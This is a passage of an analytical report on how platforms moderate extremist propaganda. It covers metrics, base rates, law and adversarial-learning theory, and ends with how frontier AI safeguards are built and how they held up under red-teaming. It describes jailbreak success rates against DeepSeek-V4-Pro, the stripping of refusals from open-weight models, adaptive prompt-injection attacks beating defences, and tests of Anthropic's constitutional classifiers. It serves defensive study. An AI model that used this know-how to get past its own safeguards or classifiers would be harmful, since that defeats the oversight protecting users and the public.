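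McCafferty argues that platforms already have the tools they need and only have to use them again. Much of the material posted by the 158 accounts he studied was unaltered official propaganda, some of it about ten years old, so he expects GIFCT's shared database to contain it already. Meta could check this by comparing the accounts' videos with the database. If most of them matched, the problem would lie in how Facebook used the hashes, and a better classifier would do little to fix it. If few matched, someone would first have to find and hash the missing videos, which is work for the kind of specialist staff that Ayad says the companies have cut.

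## How much has moderation achieved, and at what cost in wrongful removals?

Outsiders can't compare Facebook's videos with the shared database, so they judge moderation mostly by the figures that platforms publish. The simplest figure is the number of items removed. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* shows that YouTube removed 328,021 videos for promoting violence or violent extremism in the last quarter of 2024, about 3.5% of the videos it took down. It also removed 46,777 channels and 15.6 million comments for the same reason. A rise in these totals can mean that a platform got better at finding propaganda, or that supporters posted more of it.

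A rise in removals can reflect more extremist activity, more enforcement, or both. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a terrorist organisation, active in Syria, Iraq and other countries, that was trying to re-establish itself on Facebook and Instagram. Meta removed about 1,100 of the group's accounts and other assets in December 2024, then 4,300 more in February 2025. Meta had seen the group's accounts increase, but the February total also came from a two-week push by several specialist teams. Falling totals, such as the drop in Meta's action against dangerous organisations that Social Media Today reported in 2025, are just as ambiguous.

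Companies also publish a proactive rate, the share of removed content that they found before any user reported it. TikTok's was 99.3% in the first quarter of 2026 for all kinds of banned video, according to ITWeb Africa's *TikTok removes 885,000 Kenya videos*. If supporters post 10,000 banned videos, a platform has a proactive rate of 99% whether it finds 9,900 itself and removes the other 100 after reports, or finds only 990, removes 10 after reports and misses the other 9,000. Supporters seldom report propaganda they went looking for, so a video that circulates only among them may never affect the rate.

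To learn what it missed, a platform has to examine content it did not remove. YouTube has reviewers check the videos in a sample of views to estimate prevalence, the share of all views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the estimate fell from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in late 2024. More than two-thirds of that fall came in the first 18 months, and the rate has stayed close to 0.1% since late 2021.

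The fall in the share of YouTube views that go to banned videos is the best published evidence that people on a large platform now see less banned material. But the figure covers every kind of violation, not only extremism, and a percentage doesn't show how large the audience is. The NZ Herald noted in 2021 that YouTube would not say how many views banned videos had received in total. At the 2024 rate, banned videos would get about 850,000 of every billion views.

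Terrorist propaganda is so rare that this kind of sampling can miss it entirely. If one view in 100,000 were of such propaganda, a sample of 50,000 views would contain none about 61% of the time. The estimate also depends on whether reviewers recognise what they see. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes apparent rises in nudity, graphic violence and bullying largely to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If similar models search for propaganda and check the sample, they may miss the same disguised material both times.

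Like the proactive rate, survival time (how long a post stays up) leaves out posts that companies never found if they calculate it only for posts they removed. TikTok took down 94.4% of the videos in its 2026 figures within 24 hours, but those figures exclude videos it missed. A day can also be long enough to reach a large audience, so views before removal are more informative. In late 2024, about 80% of the videos YouTube removed had ten views or fewer, while 1.27% had more than 10,000. That 1.27% was about 120,000 videos, with at least 1.2 billion views in total.

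Those figures also cover all violations. The Express Tribune gave an older figure for extremism alone, reporting that 90% of the nearly 10,400 extremist videos YouTube removed in September 2018 had fewer than ten views. The other 10% could still have accounted for most of the views.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose people upload 100 million items to a platform, of which 1,000 are banned. A classifier catches 95% of the banned items and wrongly flags 0.1% of the permitted ones. It therefore flags 950 banned items and about 100,000 permitted ones, so less than 1% of its flags are correct. Most flags are wrong despite the low error rate because permitted items outnumber banned ones by about 100,000 to one.

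A platform can raise its threshold, require a second signal (such as a link to a known propaganda account), or send flagged items to human reviewers. The table uses invented but plausible numbers. At the higher threshold, the classifier catches 70% of banned items and wrongly flags 0.001% of permitted ones. The second signal confirms 90% of the classifier's correct flags and 1% of its wrong ones. Reviewers uphold 95% of correct flags and 1% of wrong ones.

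| Method | Banned items found | Permitted items wrongly flagged or removed | Share of decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Classifier with a higher threshold | 700 | 1,000 | 41% |
| Classifier and second signal | 855 | 1,000 | 46% |
| Classifier, second signal and human review | 812 | 10 | 99% |

The last row uses all three filters, which makes the decisions far more accurate but leaves up 188 banned items instead of 50. The second signal also makes human review practical. At a minute per item, reviewers would need nearly 1,700 hours to check every flag from the classifier alone, but only about 31 hours to check those the second signal confirmed.

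The table assumes that the second signal rarely makes the same mistakes as the classifier. It may often make them, because a television report on the Islamic State can contain the group's flag, chants and name. If the second signal confirmed half of the classifier's wrong flags instead of 1%, fewer than 2% of the remaining flags would be right.

Another way to reduce mistakes is to search only where propaganda is common. Meta built a system to check links, mostly to disposable file-sharing sites, that the organisation's members posted in comments under popular posts. Propaganda is much more common among such links than among random uploads. The system found more than 100 web addresses in over 10,000 comments and shares. Meta reports that every address was a correct match, but does not report how many links the system missed.

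Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, across all of Meta's rules, were correct at the end of the first half of 2026. These figures are much higher than the classifier's 0.9% partly because many other violations are far more common than terrorist propaganda. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how accurate Meta is on terrorism.

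Even a low error rate affects many people at this scale. Meta said in 2025 that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, which could still mean up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts. A software bug later that year briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million (4.8%) after further review, according to IT-Online. That percentage leaves out mistakes that nobody challenged or noticed.

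### Whose posts disappear

Footage of war crimes is especially hard to moderate, because an armed group may publish a video to attract recruits and an investigator may save the same video as evidence. The Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses in Syria, reported that YouTube's automated tools had removed more than 100,000 of its videos. Just Security's *Scramble to Erase New Zealand Attack Videos Exposes Pitfalls Too*, which cited the figure in 2019, gives no figures for how many YouTube restored or how many broke a rule on graphic violence. If a video is wrongly removed and the person who filmed it kept no other copy, the evidence may disappear before an investigator knows it existed.

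Human review should catch some of these mistakes, but a platform may suspend it under pressure. After the Christchurch attack, copies of the video reached YouTube as often as once a second, and the company suspended human review of flagged items. Just Security accepted that this might have been right in that emergency, but opposed it as a general practice.

Moderation errors also affect some groups more than others. FRA, the European Union's agency for fundamental rights, found that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. This finding is based on interviews with 62 experts, including police, regulators and company staff, not on measured error rates. It is consistent with the bias towards jihadist material in GIFCT's database, and with ISD's view that some Islamic State accounts survived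 because they posted in Kurdish instead of Arabic. If platforms scrutinize Arabic most closely, they will probably remove more Arabic posts wrongly and miss more propaganda in other languages.

An average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose 5 million of the 100 million uploads are in Arabic, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the permitted ones, compared with 0.05% in other languages. Its overall false positive rate is still about 0.1%, but Arabic speakers, who post 5% of the uploads, receive just over half of the wrongful flags.

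### Staying just inside the rules

Extremists who imitate journalists take advantage of platforms' difficulty moderating news. If a platform lowers its removal threshold to catch a fake outlet, it will also remove more real reporting. Islamic State supporters have used this tactic, and Meta found that a far-left terrorist organisation in Colombia was also redistributing its radio programmes through accounts presented as independent news outlets. Meta removed the accounts as a network and blocked links to the group's channels elsewhere, so it did not have to decide whether each broadcast looked like journalism.

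Other extremists leave out anything that would clearly break a rule. The Dutch government commissioned a study, *Blurred Boundaries* (van Ginkel, Mehra and colleagues, 2025), of whether platforms could reliably detect this sort of material. Policymakers often call it "borderline content", but the study uses the term "implicit extremist content" because no law defines "borderline". It reports that extremists deliberately keep their messages in this grey zone, and moved towards implicit messages as platforms got better at removing open support for terrorism.

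The researchers, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), tested whether people could identify such posts consistently. They wrote a codebook with five groups of indicators: concealed meaning, links to extremist groups, loaded references to events, subtle calls to action, and presumed intent to cause harm. To qualify, a post had to show a combination of indicators, and coders used further questions to exempt satire, art and legitimate debate. The team applied the codebook to posts from nine accounts on Instagram, TikTok and Reddit. Coders disagreed on the more subjective indicators, and the correct classification often depended on who was speaking and to whom.

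The researchers concluded that a universal, reliable framework is not feasible under current legal, technical and ethical conditions. This also limits software, because nobody can check a classifier more reliably than people can label its examples. But nine accounts are too few to show how common implicit content is, and the study did not set out to measure that. The platforms declined to take part, so the study's judgement that automation handles such content poorly rests on earlier research and outside experts. Meta is more optimistic, and argues that large language models can reason about content they have never seen. It reports that they help investigators find some kinds of terrorist content about ten times faster, but this does not show that they can settle cases on which trained people disagree.

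*Moderating manipulation* (Mattheis and Kingdon, 2023) describes two other ways to spread extremist ideas without giving a platform much to remove. Extremists join communities built around lawful interests, such as traditional homemaking, and gradually make their ideas seem normal there. They also sell merchandise, which spreads their ideology and raises money. Moderation still constrains these extremists, because they can't openly call for an attack or show a group's official videos. But counts of removed items can't capture that effect, since the platform removes nothing.

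### How the law changes the incentives

Under the European Union's one-hour rule, which took effect in 2022, a company that receives a removal order cannot contest it before complying and risks a penalty if it refuses. FRA found that small companies especially are likely to defer to the authorities, even when they doubt that the content is terrorist. After two orders within 12 months, a regulator can declare a company "exposed to terrorist content" and require it to take extra measures. FRA warns that companies may remove lawful posts to avoid this designation.

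Ireland's media regulator made such decisions about TikTok, X and Meta in November 2024, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Terrorist Content Online Regulation*. Meta then had three months to report what it had done, according to The Irish Times' *Meta ordered to take action* (2024). The Irish police issued only one removal order in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

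Between July 2023 and October 2026, authorities across the EU issued more than 3,400 removal orders and almost 190,000 referrals, which ask a company to check an item against its own rules. The figures are from a European Commission evaluation reported in The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). Authorities often find referrals more practical, but referrals lack the legal safeguards of an order. Some companies may also remove whatever an authority refers to them because they fear an order will follow.

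The one-hour limit is less strict than it sounds, because the hour begins when the company receives the order. By then the video may have been up for days. As of April 2025, companies had taken content down after 92% of orders.

Ecorys, a consultancy that evaluated the law for the Dutch government in 2026, found no evidence of systematic over-removal in the Netherlands. Companies had obeyed nearly all of about 330 orders within the hour. But nobody had appealed and the Dutch authority had not declared any company exposed, so the rules that worry FRA most had hardly been used. Ecorys also found it difficult to measure how the law affected the overall availability of terrorist content. In Germany, users complained about removals only 42 times in 2025 and got their content back in seven cases, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content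 online* (2026). Such small numbers may mean that mistakes are rare, or that few people know how to complain or think it worth the trouble.

Since March 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required online services to assess the risk that people will use them to spread illegal content, including terrorist material, and to run proportionate systems to limit it. Services must remove such content swiftly once they know about it, but the Act sets no one-hour deadline. A British case is therefore more likely to depend on whether a company's systems were good enough than on how it handled one video. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

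The British and EU rules both require companies to consider free expression, but the penalties for leaving illegal content up are clearer than those for removing a lawful post. This gives companies a reason to lower their thresholds for removal. When banned content is rare, a lower threshold can add thousands of false positives for each extra banned item caught. Better appeals would reduce the harm. The EU's broader Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer appeals, and the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes Meta's commitment to make its complaints system easier to use.

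### Reduced reach or displacement?

The view that moderation sharply cut extremists' reach rests on measures of audience. YouTube's prevalence estimate fell by almost 90%, and most of the videos it removes have hardly any viewers. The Reddit communities that moved to their own websites also drew fewer newcomers. Those who argue that moderation only displaced extremists cite signs of survival, such as new accounts, replacement channels and activity on other services. Meta wrote in 2026 that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them".

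The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a group can survive moderation and still lose most of its audience. In the migration studies that counted people, most of the audience did not move with the extremists, so moderation did more than displace them in those cases.

Displacement can also bring groups back to the largest platforms. Meta says that changes in enforcement elsewhere pushed some terrorist networks towards Facebook and Instagram in 2024 and early 2025. The company removed about 8,900 assets of the organisation from Syria and Iraq in operations in 2025 and early 2026, and saw its members complain that their daily work was getting harder. Meta has an interest in reporting such complaints, and the repeated operations show that the group kept trying to return.

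Nobody can add up the audience that a group gains and loses across all these services. The OECD's *Transparency reporting on terrorist and violent extremist content online* notes that companies use different metrics and definitions, which makes the industry's overall efforts hard to judge. The evidence that moderation reduces a group's reach is still stronger than the evidence that it only moves the audience elsewhere, but the size of the reduction for terrorist propaganda is unknown. Platforms could estimate it better by sampling more heavily in the languages and regions where such propaganda is most common, and by having outside specialists label the samples.

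## What does the theory of adversarial learning say about such contests?

Islamic State supporters used an emoji code on Facebook but posted official statements word for word on Telegram, and many of their Facebook accounts are now barely disguised. By 2004, computer scientists were modelling this kind of choice about when to use disguise, mostly with email spammers in mind. Their models treat filtering as a game in which each side chooses its best move against the other.

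### The price of a disguise

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier labels each message as malicious or innocent and pays a penalty for mistakes. The adversary can alter malicious messages before the classifier sees them, but every alteration has a cost. For a message x that the classifier would block, the adversary finds the cheapest version x′ that would pass, and sends it only if

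W(x, x′) < ΔU

where W is the cost of the alteration and ΔU is what the adversary gains by getting the message through. If the original would pass anyway, the adversary leaves it alone.

Much of the disadvantage of disguising a message is that it becomes less useful to the sender. A spammer won't disguise an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything. An extremist loses little by scribbling over a logo, but a post written in emoji code loses most of its power to persuade, so the code makes sense only where plain posts are removed. The model also predicts undisguised propaganda wherever enforcement is weak, as on UpScrolled.

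Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the adversary's changes. For each message, it calculates which spam messages the adversary would have turned into this one, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. An email with just enough innocent words to fall below the spam threshold therefore becomes suspicious. They tested the filter on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate emails, with a simulated spammer who could add up to 20 words to a message or replace up to 20 with synonyms.

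| Filter | Spammer's move | Spam missed | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Expects the move | Adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Uses synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Expects the move | Uses synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The test overstates how well the improved filter would work in practice, because the filter was given exact information about what changes the spammer could make and how much effort each one took. A platform has to guess both. Even with this information, the filter did less well against synonyms than against padding, and synonyms are more like coded language.

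Over repeated rounds, neither the spammer nor the filter settled on a fixed strategy. The filter stopped treating the innocent words that the spammer had been adding as signs of legitimate email, so the spammer switched to others. The old words then disappeared from new spam, the retrained filter began treating them as signs of legitimate email again, and the spammer went back to them. Boogaloo supporters also returned to old code words, although lapsed enforcement is a more likely reason in their case. The cycle in the experiment arose because each new filter was trained only on the latest round, so keeping older examples in the training data might have weakened the cycle.

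### Searching for a way through

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows how the filter works. Their attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and learns by sending test messages. The filter stays the same throughout. The attacker wants the passing message that is closest to the one they would ideally send. Its cost is

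min a(x), over every message x that the filter passes

where a(x) measures how far x departs from the ideal message, for instance by the number of words changed.

Lowd and Meek's main result concerns linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature of a message and compare the total with a threshold. The number of tests an attacker needs grows at a manageable rate as the filter considers more features. If all word changes are equally undesirable to the attacker, they can always find a message that gets through with at most twice as many changes as necessary, even without fully understanding the filter. Lowd and Meek also proved that finding out whether a particular word ever affects the verdict can be too hard to compute.

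Lowd and Meek tried the method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The typical search took between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and on how many words the attacker considered. More than half of the disguises it found took at most 17% more effort than the easiest one possible. In 16% of searches against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack failed at the start because swapping words in the body of the email could not change the filter's verdict. They thought a real spammer could probably get round this by changing other parts of the email, such as the subject line.

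An attacker needs thousands of tests only to find a nearly perfect disguise. A supporter who will settle for any recognisable version of the material that gets past moderation should need far fewer.

Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of a filter would still help an attacker after the filter's owner retrains it. The Islamic State supporters' tactics lasted for years, which suggests that such knowledge can stay useful that long, at least where platforms make little use of what they learn.

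### Rules that everyone can see

People other than spammers also adapt to the rules used to classify them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their home, because that number predicts success. Once parents know the rule, they can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

In their model, a player called Jury publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people. A player called Contestant, who stands for everyone the rule judges, can then change from x to some other y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant chooses the y that gives the largest value of

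f(y) − c(x, y)

where f is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, and a person whom the rule would reject will change only if it costs less than 2.

Suppose a platform gives each account a trust score, and raising the score by one point takes one unit of effort. Honest users start above 10 points, and extremists start at 10 or below. Users in both groups will raise their scores to get accepted only if it takes less than two units of effort. If the platform accepts every account with at least 10 points, extremists who start above 8 will get in, raising their scores if necessary. If it requires 12, no extremist will make the effort, but every honest user who needs to will. The platform then sorts everyone correctly, but honest users who start below 12 have to do extra work. The model measures only the platform's accuracy, so it ignores that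 burden.

The main result is that Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule from labelled examples if each position has its own price, as in the trust score example. When costs follow no such pattern, finding a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient method can always find even a rule that no small change would improve, which is a more modest goal, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

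Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer loses money by leaving out a link or phone number but can change the length of a post almost freely. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers adapted only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. But the spammers' responses were simulated, so the test can't show how real spammers would have responded.

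The theory implies that platforms should rely on signals that are hard to fake. Putting spaces inside a word takes almost no effort, while leaving out the link to a Telegram channel may defeat the purpose of an extremist's post. Keeping the rule secret is a weaker protection. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. But they accept that some classifiers may perform well only if their owners keep them secret.

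### Attackers who take the easy way

After these early papers, much of the research turned to attacks that change a picture so slightly that a person can't see the difference. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined the rules shared by well over fifty papers on defences, under which the attacker receives a picture chosen at random and may alter it only by a tiny amount. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to obey these rules and could not find a convincing one. Several papers described someone subtly altering a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, but that person could knock the sign over instead.

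One of their more realistic cases is someone who illegally streams a boxing match and has to get past copyright-matching software. The viewers want the streamer to succeed and will put up with cropping, a large border or a recording of a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. People who share extremist videos with sympathisers are in almost the same position.

Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence against tiny changes gives little protection against obvious ones. They tested the best defence then available for a standard set of handwritten digits by altering only the background of each picture. A person could still read every digit, but the defended model got all of them wrong. In another test, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle and typically needed only six tries to cause a mistake.

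Every classifier misses some banned items, so an attacker may get one through without altering it. A defence that makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered items helps such an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a hardened image model was worth using only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of its inputs. Banned uploads are far rarer than that on a large platform, so a defence with the same trade-off would create many new errors for each attack it stopped. It might still be worthwhile if missing an attack did much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

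One member of the team, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed with part of this reasoning. He argued that security depends less on how many mistakes a model makes than on whether attackers can easily find and repeat them, so a classifier that makes very few mistakes is still insecure if everybody knows which inputs cause them.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue from industry experience that attackers mostly use simple tactics. Many laboratory attacks depend on gradients, which show how each small change to an input would move a model's score. In slides from 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved computing gradients. They also looked at about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most were unlike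 anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small sample of the rest and found decades-old tricks.

This evidence would miss highly successful attacks, because a page that made the detector confident it was harmless would not have been in the sample. The researchers themselves write, "We cannot prove it (yet)". But attackers often lack the access that a gradient attack requires. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that network intruders can't see inside intrusion-detection software, and that its designers don't intend outsiders to query it.

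Simple methods still take skill. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last team to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject. Counting queries therefore leaves out the time people spend thinking, which may be the larger part of the effort. AI could reduce that time, since the automated attacker in *EvoHarmBench* reworded posts with no human help.

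### When one success is enough

Suppose supporters make 300 attempts to post a video, each with a 1% chance of getting past moderation, and each copy that gets through draws 1,000 views before the platform removes it. The expected audience is

n × p × views per success = 300 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 3,000 views

where n is the number of attempts and p is the chance that each one succeeds. Halving any of the three numbers halves the audience, so faster removal helps as much as better detection.

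Some people need to succeed only once, such as a person who wants one set of dangerous instructions from an AI model. Their chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With the same figures, the chance that all 300 attempts fail is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%.

| Chance of success per attempt | Expected views from 300 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
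|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30,000 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 3,000 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 30 | 3% |

A platform that cuts the success rate from 10% to 1% prevents 90% of the views, but hardly reduces the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. To bring that chance below 5%, it would have to stop all but about one attempt in 6,000. After the Christchurch attack, people tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in a day. Facebook could not realistically have blocked every copy, but each one it blocked reduced the audience.

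Propaganda usually fits the first formula, because its makers want many viewers. It can come closer to fitting the second if one supporter saves a copy before the platform removes it and then shares that copy from a private server.

### What bans and costs change

The second formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of succeeding. Suppose instead that 1% of possible disguises always work and the rest never do. Someone who tries 300 disguises at random has about a 95% chance of finding one that works, while someone who uploads the same disguised video 300 times has only a 1% chance. Supporters who copy one another's tricks therefore test a filter much less thoroughly than they would if each upload used a different disguise.

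An attacker who learns from failed attempts is more likely to succeed eventually. With a fixed 0.1% chance of success per attempt, an attacker has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. If learning from each failure raised the next attempt's chance by just 0.01 percentage points, the chance of at least one success would be 99%, even though the last attempt would still have only about a 3% chance.

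Platforms can also limit how many attempts people get. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone with ten accounts who loses each one at its fifth failure gets 50 attempts and about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. If the platform bans accounts at the first failure, the same person gets ten attempts and about a 10% chance. Gilmer and colleagues similarly note that a site might ban someone the first time they try to upload a prohibited picture. But under this rule, innocent users would also lose their accounts after a single false positive. The rule is also weaker against people with many accounts. One Islamic State supporter boasted of having 100, which would allow 100 attempts and about a 63% chance of success.

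If each attempt takes time t and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts, or t/p of time, on average to succeed once. If replacing a banned account takes ten minutes, a success takes about 17 hours at a 1% success rate and about 167 hours at 0.1%. Seventeen hours could discourage one person, but 100 supporters could share the work at ten minutes each.

Platforms can also reduce what attackers learn from each attempt. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a spam detection system at Facebook whose first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on repeated queries. The system also delays its result, which makes it harder for a spammer to tell which change mattered. Neither measure limits how much an attacker can practise privately against a published hashing algorithm such as PDQ.

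Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, apply the same reasoning to AI models. They argue that a defender can't stay ahead if new attacks take far fewer resources than new defences, which they believe is the case for these models. In moderation, defence takes fewer resources than attack when people reuse the same files, but more when every upload is new.

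### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

Developers often test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks. Gilmer and colleagues explain that this favours the defender, because an attack method that doesn't depend on the defence produces a predictable kind of input, which the developer can train a model to recognise. An adaptive evaluation instead lets the attacker respond to the defence.

Defences can look much stronger against a fixed attack than against an attacker who adapts to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had accepted, and got around seven of them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to give help its safeguards should block. Others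 targeted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. According to the paper, robustness looks "deceptively easy" to achieve when the attacker is fixed or has little computing power.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured how much more often prompt injection succeeds when attackers adapt to the defence. On one model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. On a second model the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Adapting also helps attackers who want to find out what data a model was trained on. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tested defences against such attacks, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. One defence held an attacker who was unaware of it to 0.548,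 but attackers who adapted to it scored up to 0.694.

Besides overstating how well defences work, fixed tests can rank them in the wrong order, so developers who rely on these tests may choose the weaker defence. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), the training method that did better in fixed tests on one model let through 57.4% of adaptive attacks, compared with 37.0% for its rival.

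A good result on an adaptive test doesn't prove that a defence is strong, because a better attacker might succeed where the tested one failed. Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking whether the defence seems to do better against a more powerful attacker. If it does, the test probably missed an attack, since the stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one. An adaptive test can also be too pessimistic if it gives the attacker more access or time than real attackers have. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. Many Islamic State supporters in 2026 were using tricks from 2020, so a fixed test on those tricks would be a reasonable guide to how well a defence handles routine propaganda.

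Gilmer and colleagues propose an intermediate test, in which developers leave whole families of alterations out of training and see how well the model handles them. For example, a platform could train its software on scribbled logos and added borders, then test it on videos turned into cartoons.

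## How are the safeguards on frontier AI models built, and how have they held up under expert attack?

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable ones available, use several safeguards at once because any single one can fail. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers on users' questions and the model's answers, look for misuse across conversations, ban accounts, and reserve some abilities for vetted users.

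People who test these safeguards mostly look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares it to a recipe that consistently produces accurate harmful information. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that someone without training would need detailed answers to a long series of questions to make a chemical or biological weapon. That person also couldn't tell which answers were wrong, so an occasional success would be of little use.

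### Refusal training

In refusal training, a developer gives the model examples of harmful requests and adjusts it until it declines them. Most frontier models now refuse nearly all harmful requests made openly, but this is weak evidence of how they respond to a jailbreak.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download, run and change it, but the researchers used DeepSeek's own online service. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other terrorist activities. The researchers then tried three jailbreaks, which succeeded 98–100% of the time in every subject.

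The jailbreaks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time. Somebody had shared the quickest one on social media for DeepSeek's previous model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. DeepSeek could have tried this jailbreak before release, so it probably made little effort to check for known attacks. FAR.AI attributes the results to "low-skill attackers", but its own experts carried out the test, choosing methods that need no advanced knowledge of machine learning. They did not test whether beginners could use those methods.

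Refusal training is even weaker protection once people run an open-weight model on their own computers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that people can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any classifiers around it. The developer can't repair copies already downloaded. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that the protection might not survive further training.

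### Classifiers on questions and answers

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can place classifiers around it. Anthropic calls its version constitutional classifiers, after the "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. For example, the rules might permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.

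Anthropic's researchers had a language model without safety training write questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They used software to translate and rephrase these examples and combine them with known types of jailbreak, and they had another model invent new attacks. They trained the classifiers on all of this, plus a large set of harmless conversations to reduce false alarms. Moderators of extremist content have to collect enough real posts before they can train a classifier, whereas Anthropic can write a new rule and generate examples for it straight away.

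One classifier checks the user's question. A second scores the answer as the model writes it, and can stop the model partway through.

In the first big test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One person seemed to have done it, but an error in the surrounding software had let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier flagged its answer. The safeguard therefore depends on how quickly the system stops a flagged answer, as well as on how good the classifier is.

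The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical system, which refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the stricter prototype, so they are weak evidence of the practical system's robustness.

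### The 2026 version

Further testing found weaknesses in this design, partly because the second classifier saw the answer without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that reads the two together. This made attacks harder but required 50% more computing, so the researchers looked for ways to reduce the amount needed.

The final system starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside the model as it writes. The model already calculates those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier make fewer of the same mistakes than two classifiers do.

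Paid testers attacked each design, trying to get answers to eight questions. In the table, "serious weakness" means an attack that got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused | Testers' attempts | Serious weaknesses | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
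| Old design | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

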